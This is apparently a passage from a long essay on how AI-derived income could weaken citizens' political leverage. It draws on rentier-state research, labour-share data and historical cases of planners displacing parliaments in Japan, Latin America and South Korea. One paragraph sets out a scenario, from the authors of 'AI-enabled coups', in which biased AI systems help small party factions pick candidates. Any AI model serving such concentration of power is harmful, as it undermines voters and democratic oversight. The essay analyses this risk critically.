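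If AI could do nearly all work more cheaply than people, companies would stop hiring, and governments would get their revenue from AI companies and the businesses that use AI. Spending on schools would then bring no return, so governments would cut it. People without wages couldn't bargain with an employer or pay for a political campaign, and they would end up relying on charity. A government that taxed AI heavily to support them might fall behind rival countries.

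Drago and Laine model this on the rentier state, which gets most of its income from sources, such as oil, that require little work or tax from its citizens. They suggest watching where governments get their money. In 2022, corporate taxes made up an average of 11.5 percent of revenue in the countries of the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies. Oil supplies about 30 percent of state revenue in Norway and 75 percent in Saudi Arabia. Drago and Laine expect AI to have a stronger effect than oil because it doesn't run out and could also replace the officials and soldiers whom even an oil state needs.

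Oil states sell to foreigners, however, while AI companies need customers with money to spend, at home or abroad. Drago and Laine reply that companies, governments and rich individuals could trade among themselves. That is possible, but household spending now makes up about 70 percent of the American economy, so an economy built on that trade would look very different from today's.

Oil money doesn't always make rulers neglect people either. *Position* (2026), a paper proposing a tax on the tokens that AI models process, names Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman as rentier states and says that most of their citizens live in abject poverty. This is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman. Drago and Laine themselves quote a comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea by the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog. Both countries had resource income of slightly more than $8,000 a person per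 year between 1995 and 2014, and both had autocrats who had ruled since the 1970s. Child deaths in Oman fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, while infant deaths in Equatorial Guinea fell only from 263 to 109.

Eibl and Hertog's explanation, which resembles Acemoglu's model, is that rulers who face a credible threat of revolt buy support with welfare, while those who don't can keep the money. Drago and Laine doubt that this incentive would protect people under AI, since better surveillance and cheap drones could remove the threat of revolt. Even a generous rentier state can lack democratic accountability, as in Oman, where citizens got clinics and schools but no power to remove the sultan.

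### What oil did to democracy

In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), the political scientist Michael Ross studied 113 countries from 1971 to 1997 and found that those relying more on oil exports were less democratic, and not only in the Middle East. He found some support for three explanations: governments with oil can tax little and spend freely, they can afford larger security forces, and oil wealth does not bring the education and changes in work that usually come with economic growth.

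Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo challenged such findings in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011). Countries with oil may differ from others in ways that researchers cannot measure, and a weak dictatorship may depend on oil because it never built other industries. Haber and Menaldo therefore compared each country with its own past, using data going back to 1800, and found no general tendency for resources to harm democracy. They concluded that 45 of 53 countries that relied on resources had benefited or been unaffected.

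*The Big Oil Change* (Andersen and Ross, 2014) replies to Haber and Menaldo using their own data. Many of those 53 countries did become more democratic, but so did most of the world, so the comparison has to include countries without oil. Most of the long period was also uninformative, because no country produced $100 of oil per person before 1918, and only four did in 1949.

Andersen and Ross found that from 1940 to 1980, countries with and without significant oil became democratic at almost the same rate. After 1980, countries without significant oil became democratic at more than twice the rate of countries with it. When the threshold for significant oil was raised to $500 per person, the gap was fivefold. In *The Missing Dimension of the Political Resource Curse Debate* (2017), Lall used statistical methods to fill gaps in the data and agreed with Andersen and Ross.

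They explain the change by who received the oil profits. Until the 1970s, a few international companies kept most of the profits from oil produced outside the West. Governments then nationalised the industry or forced better terms, and could fund themselves from oil. AI profits go mainly to private companies, as oil profits did before the 1970s. These companies can spend their profits on lobbying and elections, but the government still needs taxes from everyone else. Large public stakes in AI companies would bring a country closer to the conditions under which oil protected dictators.

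Those findings concern whether dictatorships become democratic, not whether democracies decay. Drago and Laine cite a 2019 study by Tania Masi and Roberto Ricciuti, who found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil but those with strong democracies did not. Damage within a democracy can also fall short of a change of regime. In *Lessons from Strange Cases* (2008), Ellis Goldberg, Erik Wibbels and Eric Mvukiyehe compared American states and found that those relying more on resources had less competitive politics.

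Norway is the usual counterexample, and *Natural Resources*, van der Ploeg's (2011) survey of the economic research, also counts Botswana as a success. The Norwegian government puts its oil revenue into a fund worth more than $300,000 for every citizen, and generally spends only about the fund's expected return. The economist Steinar Holden, who has advised the finance ministry, points out that Norway already had a stable democracy, capable officials, working courts and a critical press when it found oil. Norwegians also kept paying high taxes, so the government still has to justify its spending to people who pay for much of it.

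### Two experiments on taxes

Studies of whole countries can't easily separate the effect of taxes from other influences, so two researchers tested it directly. In *The Participation Dividend of Taxation* (2020), Jonathan Weigel studied a property tax campaign in Kananga, a large city in the Democratic Republic of Congo. The provincial government sent tax collectors door to door in a random selection of the city's 356 neighbourhoods. Most residents had never dealt with a formal tax before.

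In the neighbourhoods that collectors visited, 11.6 percent of owners paid, compared with 0.1 percent elsewhere. Residents there were also about 5 percentage points more likely to attend a public meeting with the government or submit an evaluation of its work, an increase of 31 percent. Taking part cost the average person about a day's household income. Since few people paid, much of the effect probably came from being asked to pay. Residents there also came to believe that the government collected more money, lost less of it to corruption and had a greater duty to provide services.

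Laura Paler tested the other half of the theory, that windfalls make citizens passive, in *Keeping the Public Purse* (2013). She ran an awareness campaign with 1,863 people in Blora, an Indonesian district near a large oil field. The campaign led some of them to think the district's budget came from their taxes and others to think it came from windfalls. Those who thought of taxes were more willing to monitor the budget and to act against the politicians in office. But Paler also told some participants how the district spent its money, and this made people more concerned about the misuse of windfalls too.

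Both experiments support the idea that taxes make people demand more from a government. But they measured small acts over a short time in places with weak public services, and neither shows that politicians met those demands. Paler's result also suggests that if citizens can see how a government spends the money it gets from AI companies, they may watch that spending almost as closely as they watch how it spends their taxes.

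### How much governments still depend on workers

Kulveit and colleagues say that the American labour share has stayed at around 60 percent for over a century, but it looks less stable in newer figures. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics put the labour share for nonfarm businesses at 53.8 percent in the third quarter of 2025, the lowest since its records began in 1947. This measure was above 60 percent for most of the late twentieth century. The International Labour Organization estimates that the global labour share fell from 53.0 percent in 2014 to 52.4 percent in 2024.

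AI can't be the main cause of the decline in the American labour share, which began around 2000. Other causes economists cite include trade, weaker unions and the growth of very large companies that employ few people for their size. But the decline shows that the labour share can fall by several percentage points without any change in who may vote.

Evidence on how AI affects jobs is mixed. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), by Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen, uses records from ADP, the largest American payroll company. It finds that since late 2022, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 has fallen by 13 percent in the occupations most exposed to AI, relative to less exposed ones. Employment of older workers in the same occupations did not fall. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), by Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard, links surveys of 25,000 Danish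 workers to official records and finds almost no effect on pay or hours in 11 exposed occupations. Both results could be true if companies first respond to AI by hiring fewer beginners, which would hardly change the average for all workers.

Tax revenue has changed least. In the 2025 financial year the US government collected about $5.2 trillion, half of it from individual income tax and a third from payroll taxes. Corporate tax raised about $450 billion, or 9 percent, and would have to grow almost tenfold to match the other two combined. Income from public shareholdings is smaller still. The government's entire stake in Intel, at its price on 1 December, was worth about half of 1 percent of a year's revenue. If the fund that Senator Sanders proposes paid its estimated dividend every year, the payments would equal about 7 percent of current revenue, but they would go to citizens, not the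 budget.

The United States is therefore far from being a rentier state, but the income tax figures overstate how much it relies on ordinary workers. The top 1 percent of taxpayers pay about 40 percent of federal income tax, some of it on investments, while the lower-earning half pay about 3 percent. If political influence simply followed tax payments, poorer Americans would have lost most of theirs long ago. However, they also pay payroll and sales taxes, which complicates the comparison.

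### Slow adoption

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that even very capable AI will change the economy slowly, over decades. Companies have to redesign their work, train people and satisfy regulators before they benefit from a new technology. Electric power took about forty years to transform factories, because owners first had to rebuild them around smaller motors. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect many people to move into jobs supervising AI, which would leave them with labor they could withhold.

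Adoption is fast in some respects. Few companies have reached Anthropic's level of revenue as quickly. But the Danish study suggests that a business can buy a great deal of AI and still employ nearly the same people. Narayanan and Kapoor may therefore be right about employment, even though AI models have improved very quickly since they wrote. Slow change is consistent with the argument of Kulveit and colleagues, which doesn't assume a sudden jump, but it would give legislatures time to write tax laws and limits on surveillance while most voters still have jobs.

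### Votes without economic leverage

Pensioners are a good test of whether people need economic power to have political influence. Most do little or no paid work, yet politicians in both American parties promise not to cut their benefits. About three quarters of Americans aged 65 and over voted in 2024, compared with fewer than half of those under 25. However, most other adults work and expect to retire one day. Nobody knows whether a parliament would protect a population in which almost everyone did little or no paid work.

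Rose Hadshar, who co-wrote *AI-enabled coups*, answered this objection in an interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi in December 2025. She does not expect countries like the United States to take away the vote. She imagines elections in which small groups within the parties use biased AI systems to help choose the candidates, and the candidate who offers the best handouts wins. Voters would be content because they were getting richer, while a few people would decide foreign policy and what to invest in.

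Acemoglu's slides contain a model of roughly this situation. Democracy gives citizens an advantage η, and a small elite of M members spends money on influence. Each unit of spending has an effect φ. Under democracy, each member spends an extra η/(φM), which exactly cancels the citizens' advantage. If that advantage is 100, each unit of spending has an effect of 2 and the elite has ten members, each member spends 5 more. If AI doubled the effect of spending, each member would need to spend only 2.5 more.

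The cancellation is exact only because the model assumes that the elite can buy influence as effectively in a democracy as in a dictatorship and that citizens never organise. When Acemoglu limits what the elite can buy under democracy, the vote matters again. Real democracies fall in between. According to a 2013 study he cites, they collect more tax than dictatorships but reduce inequality little, if at all. Laws on political spending and lobbying would therefore matter more as citizens lost other kinds of leverage.

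### Owning the machines

Citizens could also replace their wages with a share of what AI earns, through a public fund or direct payments. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) suggests a value-added tax on AI services with rebates, and looks for an arrangement that would give people leverage like workers' power to withhold labour. A rebate alone wouldn't give them that leverage, because recipients would have nothing to withhold.

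Alaska has tried something close to public ownership. It puts part of its oil revenue into the Alaska Permanent Fund, which has paid residents a yearly dividend since 1982, and it has no state income tax. In 2016 the governor, Bill Walker, vetoed about half of the money for the dividend, and the next year the state's supreme court ruled that residents had no right to a payment that legislators had not approved. Voters could still respond, and in 2018 they elected Mike Dunleavy, who had promised much larger dividends. But he shares the decision with legislators, who also need oil money for schools and roads, and the 2025 dividend was $1,000, well below what the formula in state law would have paid.

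## Past alliances of planners, firms and rulers that displaced parliaments

Governments still need their citizens' work and taxes, but in the last century several tried to develop their economies without their citizens' representatives. In Japan, Brazil, Argentina, South Korea and Chile, rulers promised to end a crisis or catch up with richer countries. Engineers and economists drew up the plans, and large companies carried out much of the work. Parliament lost its power in all five countries, in Japan partly through its own votes.

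### Japan's slump and the army's experiment in Manchuria

Party leaders headed every Japanese government from 1924 to early 1932, and a 1925 law gave the vote to nearly all men aged 25 and over. However, the 1889 constitution placed the army and navy under the emperor's direct command. The Diet, Japan's parliament, could refuse new military spending, but neither it nor the cabinet could direct military operations.

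The Great Depression cut the price of silk by about half, and about two million Japanese farm families relied on silk. On 18 September 1931, officers of the Japanese army guarding a railway in north-east China blew up part of the track, blamed Chinese soldiers and began to conquer Manchuria. The cabinet had not approved this, but accepted it afterwards. In March 1932 the army set up Manchukuo, a nominally independent state under the last Chinese emperor, Puyi. Two months later naval officers shot dead Japan's prime minister, Inukai Tsuyoshi, and no party leader headed a government again until after the Second World War.

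Manchukuo never held a national election, which made it a convenient place to try out a planned economy. Nobusuke Kishi, a rising official in Tokyo's Ministry of Commerce and Industry, went there in 1936 and soon ran much of its industrial policy. The officers around him distrusted the zaibatsu, family-owned business groups such as Mitsui and Mitsubishi, so they and Kishi turned to Yoshisuke Ayukawa, the founder of Nissan. Ayukawa moved his holding company to Manchukuo in 1937, and Manchukuo's government took half of the shares and guaranteed investors a return.

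A five-year plan set targets for steel, coal and other war materials. Output rose but missed many targets, partly because Ayukawa got little of the foreign investment he had counted on. The mines depended on Chinese workers, many of whom the authorities forced to work there.

### How the Diet gave its powers away

Officials then used the same methods at home. Janis Mimura, in *Technocratic Visions of Empire*, traces these methods to the Resource Bureau of 1927, the first of several planning bodies that combined military officers and civilian officials. After full-scale war with China began in July 1937, the government merged the bureau into a Cabinet Planning Board, which planned the use of materials across all the ministries. In December 1938 it set up the Asia Development Board, also above the ministries, to oversee policy in occupied China. This probably made it harder for the Diet to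 find out who was responsible for decisions, because ministers answered only for their own departments, while the plans came from boards above them.

The boards also gave engineers influence they had sought for years. Lawyers held most of the senior posts in Japan's civil service, and engineers had formed an association in 1920 to raise their standing. At first its guiding spirit was "democracy and trade unionism", but by 1935 its slogan was "technological patriotism". One of its leaders, Takenosuke Miyamoto, became head of the Asia Development Board's technology section. He argued that the government should coordinate all technology policy and that Japan should advance two steps for every step China took, so that China would always need Japan.

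The Diet itself passed laws for one industry after another, including steel and synthetic petroleum in 1937 and machine tools and aircraft in 1938. These laws typically gave licensed companies subsidies or tax relief and let officials approve the companies' plans.

The most important law was the National Mobilisation Law, which Prince Fumimaro Konoe's cabinet put to the Diet in February 1938. It let the government control wages, prices, factories, profits and newspapers by ordinance, without another vote. The government could use these powers in any war or "incident", the official word for the undeclared war in China. Members of both main parties objected that this would make the constitution meaningless. Kenryō Satō, an army officer explaining the bill to a committee, shouted at members to shut up.

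The Diet still passed the bill in March. The war was popular, many members feared the army, and a small socialist party welcomed state control of business. The government had also assured members that it did not intend to use the law for the war in China, but it began to do so within months.

Members could still read each ordinance and question ministers about it, but reversing one was much harder. Repealing the law would have taken a majority in both chambers, one of them unelected, and the emperor's approval. The Diet also had little control over money, because it voted war funds into a special account that treated the whole war as a single financial year, so the government owed it no final accounts until the war ended.

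In February 1940 Takao Saitō, a member of Japan's House of Representatives, asked in a speech what the war in China was for. The House expelled him by 296 votes to 7. That summer the political parties dissolved themselves, and many of their members joined the Imperial Rule Assistance Association, Prime Minister Fumimaro Konoe's new national organisation. In the 1942 election, government-endorsed candidates won 381 of 466 seats.

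### What business could refuse

Companies resisted more successfully than the Diet did. In late 1938 the army wanted to use the mobilisation law to control dividends and bank lending. Finance minister Seihin Ikeda, a former head of Mitsui, objected, and the 1939 ordinance that followed mainly required companies to seek permission to pay high dividends.

In 1940 the Planning Board proposed to separate company ownership from management, so that managers would work to state targets instead of seeking profits for shareholders. Business leaders attacked this as communism. The commerce minister, Ichizō Kobayashi, a railway magnate, forced out Kishi, by then his deputy. Police arrested several of the Board's planners as suspected communists. The cabinet approved a milder plan. In 1941 the government set up associations to control each major industry, and company executives ran most of them. The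 four largest zaibatsu held about 10 percent of the capital of Japanese companies in 1937 and about 24 percent in 1945.

Companies could bargain because the army needed their factories every month. The Diet's bargaining power came mainly from its vote on new laws, and it had given much of that power away in 1938.

### Defeat and Kishi's return

The planners' economic record looks good only until 1940. By the economist Angus Maddison's estimates, Japan's output per person rose by 56 percent between 1931 and 1940, then fell by more than half by 1945. Nearly half of the rise came before 1938. Korekiyo Takahashi, a veteran party politician who became finance minister in December 1931, took Japan off the gold standard and borrowed to revive demand. Soldiers murdered him in February 1936 after he tried to hold down the military budget. Much of the later growth came from making weapons. The war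 killed about 3.1 million Japanese people and many millions of others across Asia.

Japan's defeat ended the alliance. The Diet repealed the mobilisation law in December 1945, and under the 1947 constitution the cabinet answers to the Diet. Kishi had rejoined the government in 1941 as commerce minister and signed the declaration of war on the United States. The Americans held him for three years as a suspected war criminal, then released him without trial. He returned to the Diet in 1953 and became prime minister in 1957.

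In May 1960 Kishi sent police into the Diet to carry out opposition members who were blocking a vote on a new security treaty with the United States, and his party passed it after midnight. Hundreds of thousands of people protested. The treaty took effect, but Kishi announced his resignation the same day. He had been about as impatient with the Diet as in the 1930s, but this time the press, the unions and rivals in his own party could punish him for it.

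### "Techno-fascism" and its critics

In *Planning for Empire* (2011), Mimura calls this system "techno-fascism" and defines it as authoritarian rule in which the state merges with military and civilian planning agencies and technocrats control the result. Its planners thought both free-market capitalism and Soviet communism were outdated. They wanted managers to run the economy for the nation and used the emperor's prestige to win obedience.

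*Praise where it's due for Japanese fascism* (2011), a Japan Times review of Mimura's book, quotes one such official, who wrote in the early 1930s that "the spirit of the civilization and politics of mankind is fascist ideology". Mimura nevertheless portrays the planners as rational and conscientious public servants. This makes the case more worrying, because selecting honest officials would not have prevented it. It also fits O'Donnell's observation that officials can evade oversight in good faith.

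Historians disagree about whether wartime Japan was fascist. Brown (2018), in *Perceptions of Fascism and the New Bureaucrats in Early Shōwa Japan*, disputes the claim that Japanese scholars agree it was. Marxist historians made the view that Japan was fascist dominant in the 1950s and 1960s, but in the 1970s Takashi Itō argued that the concept was too vague to be useful, and opinion has been divided since. The Canadian historian E. H. Norman wrote in 1940 that the strength of the bureaucracy had prevented a fascist state. Other sceptics point out that Japan had no mass party that seized power and no dictator like Hitler or Mussolini.

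Brown also shows that people in the 1930s used "fascist" very loosely and that some influential reforming officials criticised fascism. This weakens the case for a blanket label, but it weakens Mimura's argument less than those of the writers on culture and literature whom Brown mainly criticises. Many of Brown's examples come from the Home Ministry, which ran the police and local government, whereas Mimura focuses on economic planners. Brown accepts that technocratic officials were important in mobilising the country for war.

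The evidence about accountability doesn't depend on the label, because the Diet gave its powers away whether or not Konoe's government was fascist.

### The comparison with Silicon Valley

In the February 2025 New Yorker article *Techno-Fascism Comes to America*, Kyle Chayka applied Mimura's term "techno-fascism" to Elon Musk and other technology executives around President Trump. Mimura warned him in an interview that applying technical ideas and rationality to a whole society leads towards something almost totalitarian. DOGE resembled a Japanese planning board in some ways. It worked across departments, its staff claimed technical skill, and Congress had not designed it.

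Japanese officials tried to control companies, which resisted. By contrast, Fair Observer's *The New Road to Serfdom*, which draws on Mimura's book, describes the company boards and chief executives who control digital systems as today's central planners. But they make decisions for private companies, so the comparison fits better where companies do the work of government, as the WISeR contractors do. Coeckelbergh (2026), in *Technofascism*, sees "striking resemblances" between the effects of digital technology and historical fascism, though these alone can't establish that the same process is under way.

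The political setting is also very different. Japanese officers murdered a prime minister and a finance minister, and an army outside civilian control backed the planners. American voters gave control of Congress to the opposition in November 2026. The strongest parallel is narrower than fascism. A legislature can pass a broad law in a crisis, accept assurances about how the executive will use it, and then find that it cannot easily take the power back.

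### O'Donnell's theory of bureaucratic authoritarianism

Many social scientists in the 1960s expected countries to become more democratic as they grew richer. Yet two of the most industrialised countries in South America, Brazil and Argentina, fell under military rule in 1964 and 1966. O'Donnell tried to explain why in *Modernization and Bureaucratic-Authoritarianism* (1973). His argument has four steps:

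1. A poor country starts to industrialise by making simple consumer goods behind high tariffs. Factory workers become numerous, and politicians win their votes with higher wages and welfare.
2. The home market for simple goods fills up. The country now needs heavy industry such as steel and machinery, a change that O'Donnell called "deepening", and this requires large investments, often from abroad. Meanwhile it runs short of foreign currency, and prices rise fast.
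3. Investors want low wages and predictable policy, but organised workers can block both through strikes and elections.
4. Officers, economists and managers, many of whom trained abroad, conclude that they could run the country better. They form an alliance, seize power and shut workers out of politics.

He called the result "bureaucratic authoritarianism" because institutions, mainly the armed forces and the civil service, ruled through officials who claimed technical competence. It differed from an old-fashioned dictatorship built around one strongman.

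### Brazil after 1964

In Brazil, prices were rising by almost 90 percent a year when the army overthrew the left-wing president, João Goulart, on 1 April 1964. Business leaders had helped build support for a coup through a research institute they financed. Congress declared Goulart's office vacant while he was still in the country. The military commanders then issued an Institutional Act on their own authority and expelled 40 legislators. The remaining members elected General Humberto Castelo Branco president.

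The commanders kept Congress open, but under the Act a president's bill became law automatically if each chamber failed to vote on it within 30 days. The government could therefore pass laws without a majority when Congress was slow or absent.

In Brazil, the economists Roberto Campos and Octávio Bulhões held down wages, reformed taxes and set up a central bank. In December 1968 the lower house voted 216 to 141 against letting the government prosecute a member who had criticised the army. The president closed Congress for ten months and gave himself the power to legislate in its place. The finance minister, Antônio Delfim Netto, could then change taxes and spending by decree.

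The economy grew by about 11 percent a year from 1968 to 1973, but the gains were uneven. The Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality from 0 to 1, rose from about 0.50 in 1960 to 0.57 in 1970. The government later borrowed heavily abroad to keep growth going. By the mid-1980s it owed about $100 billion, and prices were more than tripling every year.

The regime had always kept some elections, and its opponents came to benefit from them. In 1974 the opposition party won 16 of the 22 Senate seats at stake. In 1984 millions of people marched for a directly elected president. A constitutional amendment to allow this fell 22 votes short in the lower house, but an electoral college chose a civilian president the next year, and a new constitution followed in 1988.

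### Argentina after 1966

General Juan Carlos Onganía removed Argentina's President Arturo Illia in June 1966. Illia's government looked weak, and many officers feared that supporters of the exiled former president Juan Perón would win the next elections. The economy, however, had grown by about 10 percent in both 1964 and 1965. The army dissolved Congress, the provincial legislatures and the political parties, replaced the Supreme Court and issued a statute that ranked above the constitution. Onganía promised an economic phase, then a social one, and only then a return to politics, for which he set no date.

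Onganía's economy minister, Adalbert Krieger Vasena, devalued the currency, froze wages and attracted foreign companies. Inflation fell from about 30 percent to under 8 percent by 1969. In May that year, car workers and students took over much of the city of Córdoba. With no parliament or legal parties, the government had few other ways of learning how angry people were. The army replaced Onganía in 1970 and held elections in 1973, which Perón's party won. A far more violent military regime took power in 1976.

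### What Collier and his colleagues disputed

*The New Authoritarianism in Latin America* (1979), a collection edited by the political scientist David Collier, tested O'Donnell's theory against more of the history. José Serra, a Brazilian economist, showed that the theory's timing was wrong for Brazil. The country's big push into heavy industry came under an elected president, Juscelino Kubitschek, between 1956 and 1961. After the coup, cars and household appliances led the boom, and the government made its own push into heavy industry only in the mid-1970s. The economist Albert Hirschman found little sign that the coup-makers intended to deepen industry.

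Collier noted that Colombia and Venezuela kept elected governments while they industrialised. He suggested splitting bureaucratic authoritarianism into parts, such as the exclusion of workers and the role of technocrats, and explaining each separately. These criticisms greatly weaken the theory's claim that economic conditions made authoritarian rule necessary. O'Donnell's account of the coalition holds up better, because officers, economists and investors in Brazil and Argentina did cooperate and agreed that workers had too much influence. A government that claims growth requires a weaker parliament may therefore be presenting its allies' preference as an economic necessity.

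### South Korea from 1961 to 1987

General Park Chung-hee seized power in South Korea in May 1961, when the country was one of the poorest in Asia and its elected government was less than a year old. The coup doesn't fit O'Donnell's theory, because South Korea had no large industrial working class to suppress. Park dissolved the National Assembly, took over the commercial banks and arrested leading businessmen for corruption. He released them on the understanding that they would build factories. An Economic Planning Board set targets and controlled the budget. Because the state controlled credit, planners could discipline companies, an arrangement Evans later called embedded autonomy.

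Park restored the Assembly in 1963 and won three presidential elections, the last by 53 percent to 45. In August 1972, at the request of big business, he used a decree to freeze companies' debts to private moneylenders. That October he declared martial law, dissolved the Assembly again and held a referendum on a new constitution while the Assembly was closed. The new constitution let the president in effect choose a third of the Assembly's members and rule by emergency decree. In 1973 a small group under an engineer, O Won-chol, began planning steel, shipbuilding and chemicals from the president's office and ranked above even the Planning Board.

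South Korea's economy grew by about 9 percent a year under Park Chung-hee. The chief of his intelligence agency shot him dead in 1979, and another general, Chun Doo-hwan, took over and sent troops to crush an uprising in Gwangju. In June 1987 huge protests, in which office workers joined students, forced the regime to accept a directly elected president. Growth had helped to create the educated middle class that ended military rule 26 years after Park's coup.

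### Chile's economists and the rules they left behind

Chile's coup of 11 September 1973 came when prices were rising by several hundred percent a year under the socialist president Salvador Allende. General Augusto Pinochet's junta closed Congress within two weeks and took over its power to make laws. The junta had no economic programme, but a group of economists had written one with help from businessmen, a plan so thick that people called it "the brick". Many of these economists had studied at the University of Chicago under an exchange agreement from the 1950s, so they became known as the "Chicago Boys".

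The economists cut tariffs and spending, sold state companies and freed prices. Output fell by about 13 percent in 1975, grew quickly from 1977 to 1981, then fell by about 14 percent in 1982 after banks borrowed too much abroad. The government had to take over many of the banks it had privatised. Growth returned in the later 1980s under more cautious policies.

Pinochet lost a referendum on his rule in 1988 by 56 percent to 44 and left the presidency in 1990, but the constitution he had introduced in 1980 stayed in force. In the 1989 elections his opponents won 22 of the 38 elected Senate seats, but nine more senators were appointed, so they held 22 of the 47 seats. Laws on subjects such as schools and the armed forces needed four sevenths of each chamber, or 27 senators, so the government had to find five votes among its opponents. The appointed seats lasted until 2006, and the four-sevenths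 rule until 2023. Voters rejected proposed replacements for the constitution in 2022 and 2023.

The junta also made the central bank independent in October 1989, two months before the elections. Although the arrangement resembles the Bank of England's on paper, an unelected body designed it, and the next Congress would have needed a supermajority to change it. Elected governments of both left and right later kept the bank's independence, which gave it some of the consent it had lacked at first.

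### Soldiers first or planners first

In Brazil, Argentina, South Korea and Chile, soldiers closed or subordinated parliament, and planners gained power afterwards. Economists and businessmen gave the new rulers a purpose and often helped prepare the coup, but they could not have shut a parliament on their own. In Japan, the Diet met and voted on budgets throughout the war, and the country held an election in 1942. The Diet gave up its powers by passing a law, expelling a critic and letting its parties dissolve.

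The difference is one of degree, because members of the Diet voted under the threat of violence after the murders of 1932 and 1936. South Korea in 1972 falls between the two, since an elected president used the army against an assembly that his own party controlled. But Japan is the closest parallel for a democracy whose army obeys the government. A time limit in the mobilisation law, or a rule that each ordinance lapsed unless the Diet approved it, would at least have made members decide again, whereas a ban on military coups would not have saved the Diet.

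### Whether such regimes grow faster

Park's South Korea is the most persuasive case for planners unaccountable to a parliament. The economist William Easterly explained in *Benevolent Autocrats* (2011) why such examples mislead. People notice that most of the fastest-growing countries were autocracies and conclude that autocracy brings fast growth, but they overlook the autocracies that failed. The table illustrates this mistake with invented numbers.

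| Regime | Countries | Income per person grows 6% a year | Grows 2% a year | Shrinks 1% a year | Average growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autocracy | 100 | 10 | 70 | 20 | 1.8% |
| Democracy | 50 | 1 | 47 | 2 | 2.0% |

Ten of the eleven fastest-growing countries in the table are autocracies. But an autocracy is twice as likely to shrink as to grow that fast, and autocracies grow slightly less on average. Easterly found that real growth rates also vary much more among autocracies than among democracies, without being higher on average. He doubted that leaders deserve credit for good years, since growth often varies widely under the same ruler. Chile's economists oversaw both the boom of the late 1970s and the crash of 1982.

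*Democracy Does Cause Growth* (2019), by Daron Acemoglu, Suresh Naidu, Pascual Restrepo and James Robinson, offers a more direct test, using data on 175 countries from 1960 to 2010. Countries tend to become democracies just after their income has dropped, which distorts simple comparisons. The economists therefore compared each new democracy with countries whose income had recently followed a similar path but whose regime had not changed. Becoming a democracy raised income per person by about 20 percent over 25 years, which would lift annual growth from, say, 2 percent to about 2.7 percent.

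In 2008 Hristos Doucouliagos and Mehmet Ali Ulubaşoğlu combined the results of 84 studies and found that democracy had no direct effect on growth. Luis Martínez (2022) compared official growth figures with satellite measurements of night-time light and estimated that autocracies overstate their yearly growth by about 35 percent.

This doesn't show how South Korea would have grown with a working parliament after 1961. It was already benefiting from a land reform that its elected Assembly had passed in 1949, and its economy grew by about 8 percent a year in the decade after 1987. Chile's economy grew by about 3 percent a year under Pinochet and about 7 percent from 1990 to 1998. Part of the later growth came from his reforms, as his defenders argue, but the elected governments kept most of those reforms while raising taxes and social spending, and voters re-elected them. Japan's postwar planners,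 many of whom had worked in the wartime ministries, had to get their budgets and laws through an elected Diet, and the economy grew by more than 9 percent a year from 1955 to 1973.

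## Past crises in which elected oversight survived, and a comparison of all the cases

Governments have also given experts and companies unusual powers in a crisis while their legislatures kept working. The United States did so during the Great Depression, in the early nuclear age and in the financial crisis of 2008, and Italy did so in the euro crisis of 2011. These legislatures did not always effectively check the people they had empowered.

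### The National Recovery Administration

When Franklin Roosevelt became president in March 1933, about a quarter of American workers were unemployed. In June he signed the National Industrial Recovery Act, which let each industry write its own "code of fair competition". Trade associations drafted the codes, which set minimum wages, maximum hours and often minimum prices. Once the president approved a code, it bound every firm in the industry, including those that had opposed it, and firms that followed it were exempt from antitrust law. A firm that broke a code could be fined up to $500 a day, according to the Social Welfare History Project's *National Recovery Administration*.

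Hugh Johnson, a former general, ran the National Recovery Administration (NRA), which managed the codes. The agency had about 4,500 staff, 546 codes and 11,000 orders interpreting them, according to *Clarence Darrow and the National Recovery Review Board* (Hannon, 2010). In April 1934 a New Jersey court fined a tailor, Jacob Maged, $100 and sentenced him to 30 days in jail for charging 35 cents to press a suit when the code required 40. He served three days.

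Small firms complained that big ones used the codes to drive them out of business, since a small manufacturer's only advantage was often a lower price. Two senators took up their case, and in March 1934 Roosevelt created a review board under the famous lawyer Clarence Darrow. Johnson expected the board to report to him and told Darrow, "I am the big cheese here." Darrow went to Roosevelt, who agreed to receive the reports himself.

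In nearly four months the board held 57 public hearings, examined 34 codes and concluded that they promoted monopoly. According to the board's lawyer, the administration held back its first report for 17 days while Johnson wrote a reply. One member, John Sinclair, resigned and complained that the board had heard mostly one side and had no research staff. His complaint had merit, although Darrow let the industries' representatives cross-examine witnesses. Darrow also weakened his case by signing a separate statement in favour of socialised ownership. Still, the hearings gave opponents of the codes a public record that Johnson's agency would not have produced.

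The NRA also depended on the public. Firms that followed the codes could display a blue eagle, and the government urged people to buy from them. Taylor and Klein (2008) argue in *An anatomy of a cartel* that firms complied as long as they expected customers to reward them for displaying the emblem, and stopped when that expectation faded. Their evidence is data on output and wages in different industries.

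Under the *National Industrial Recovery Act*, reproduced by DocsTeach, the NRA would close after two years unless Congress renewed it, so Roosevelt had to ask for an extension in 1935. He wanted two more years, but the Senate Finance Committee voted 16 to 4 to offer him less than ten months and to ban most price fixing, according to Time's *Recovery* column.

Then the U.S. Supreme Court decided *A. L. A. Schechter Poultry Corp. v. United States* (1935). Prosecutors had charged a Brooklyn poultry company with breaking the Live Poultry Code by, among other things, letting customers choose individual chickens. The government argued that the Depression justified broad powers and that each industry understood its own problems best. The judges answered unanimously that "extraordinary conditions do not create or enlarge constitutional power". Congress could let others fill in the details of a policy,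 but it had to set the policy itself. The Act listed only broad aims, such as industrial recovery, so the president could approve almost any code he liked. By contrast, Congress had written the rules for railways itself, and the commission that applied them had to hold hearings and base its orders on evidence.

The judges also rejected the claim that the codes were voluntary cooperation, because the codes bound firms that had never agreed to them. The White House accord with AI companies would probably survive this test, since it binds nobody. Since the 1930s, the Court has seldom struck down a law for delegating too much power. In 2025 it allowed a private company to help calculate a charge on telephone services because a federal agency made the final decision.

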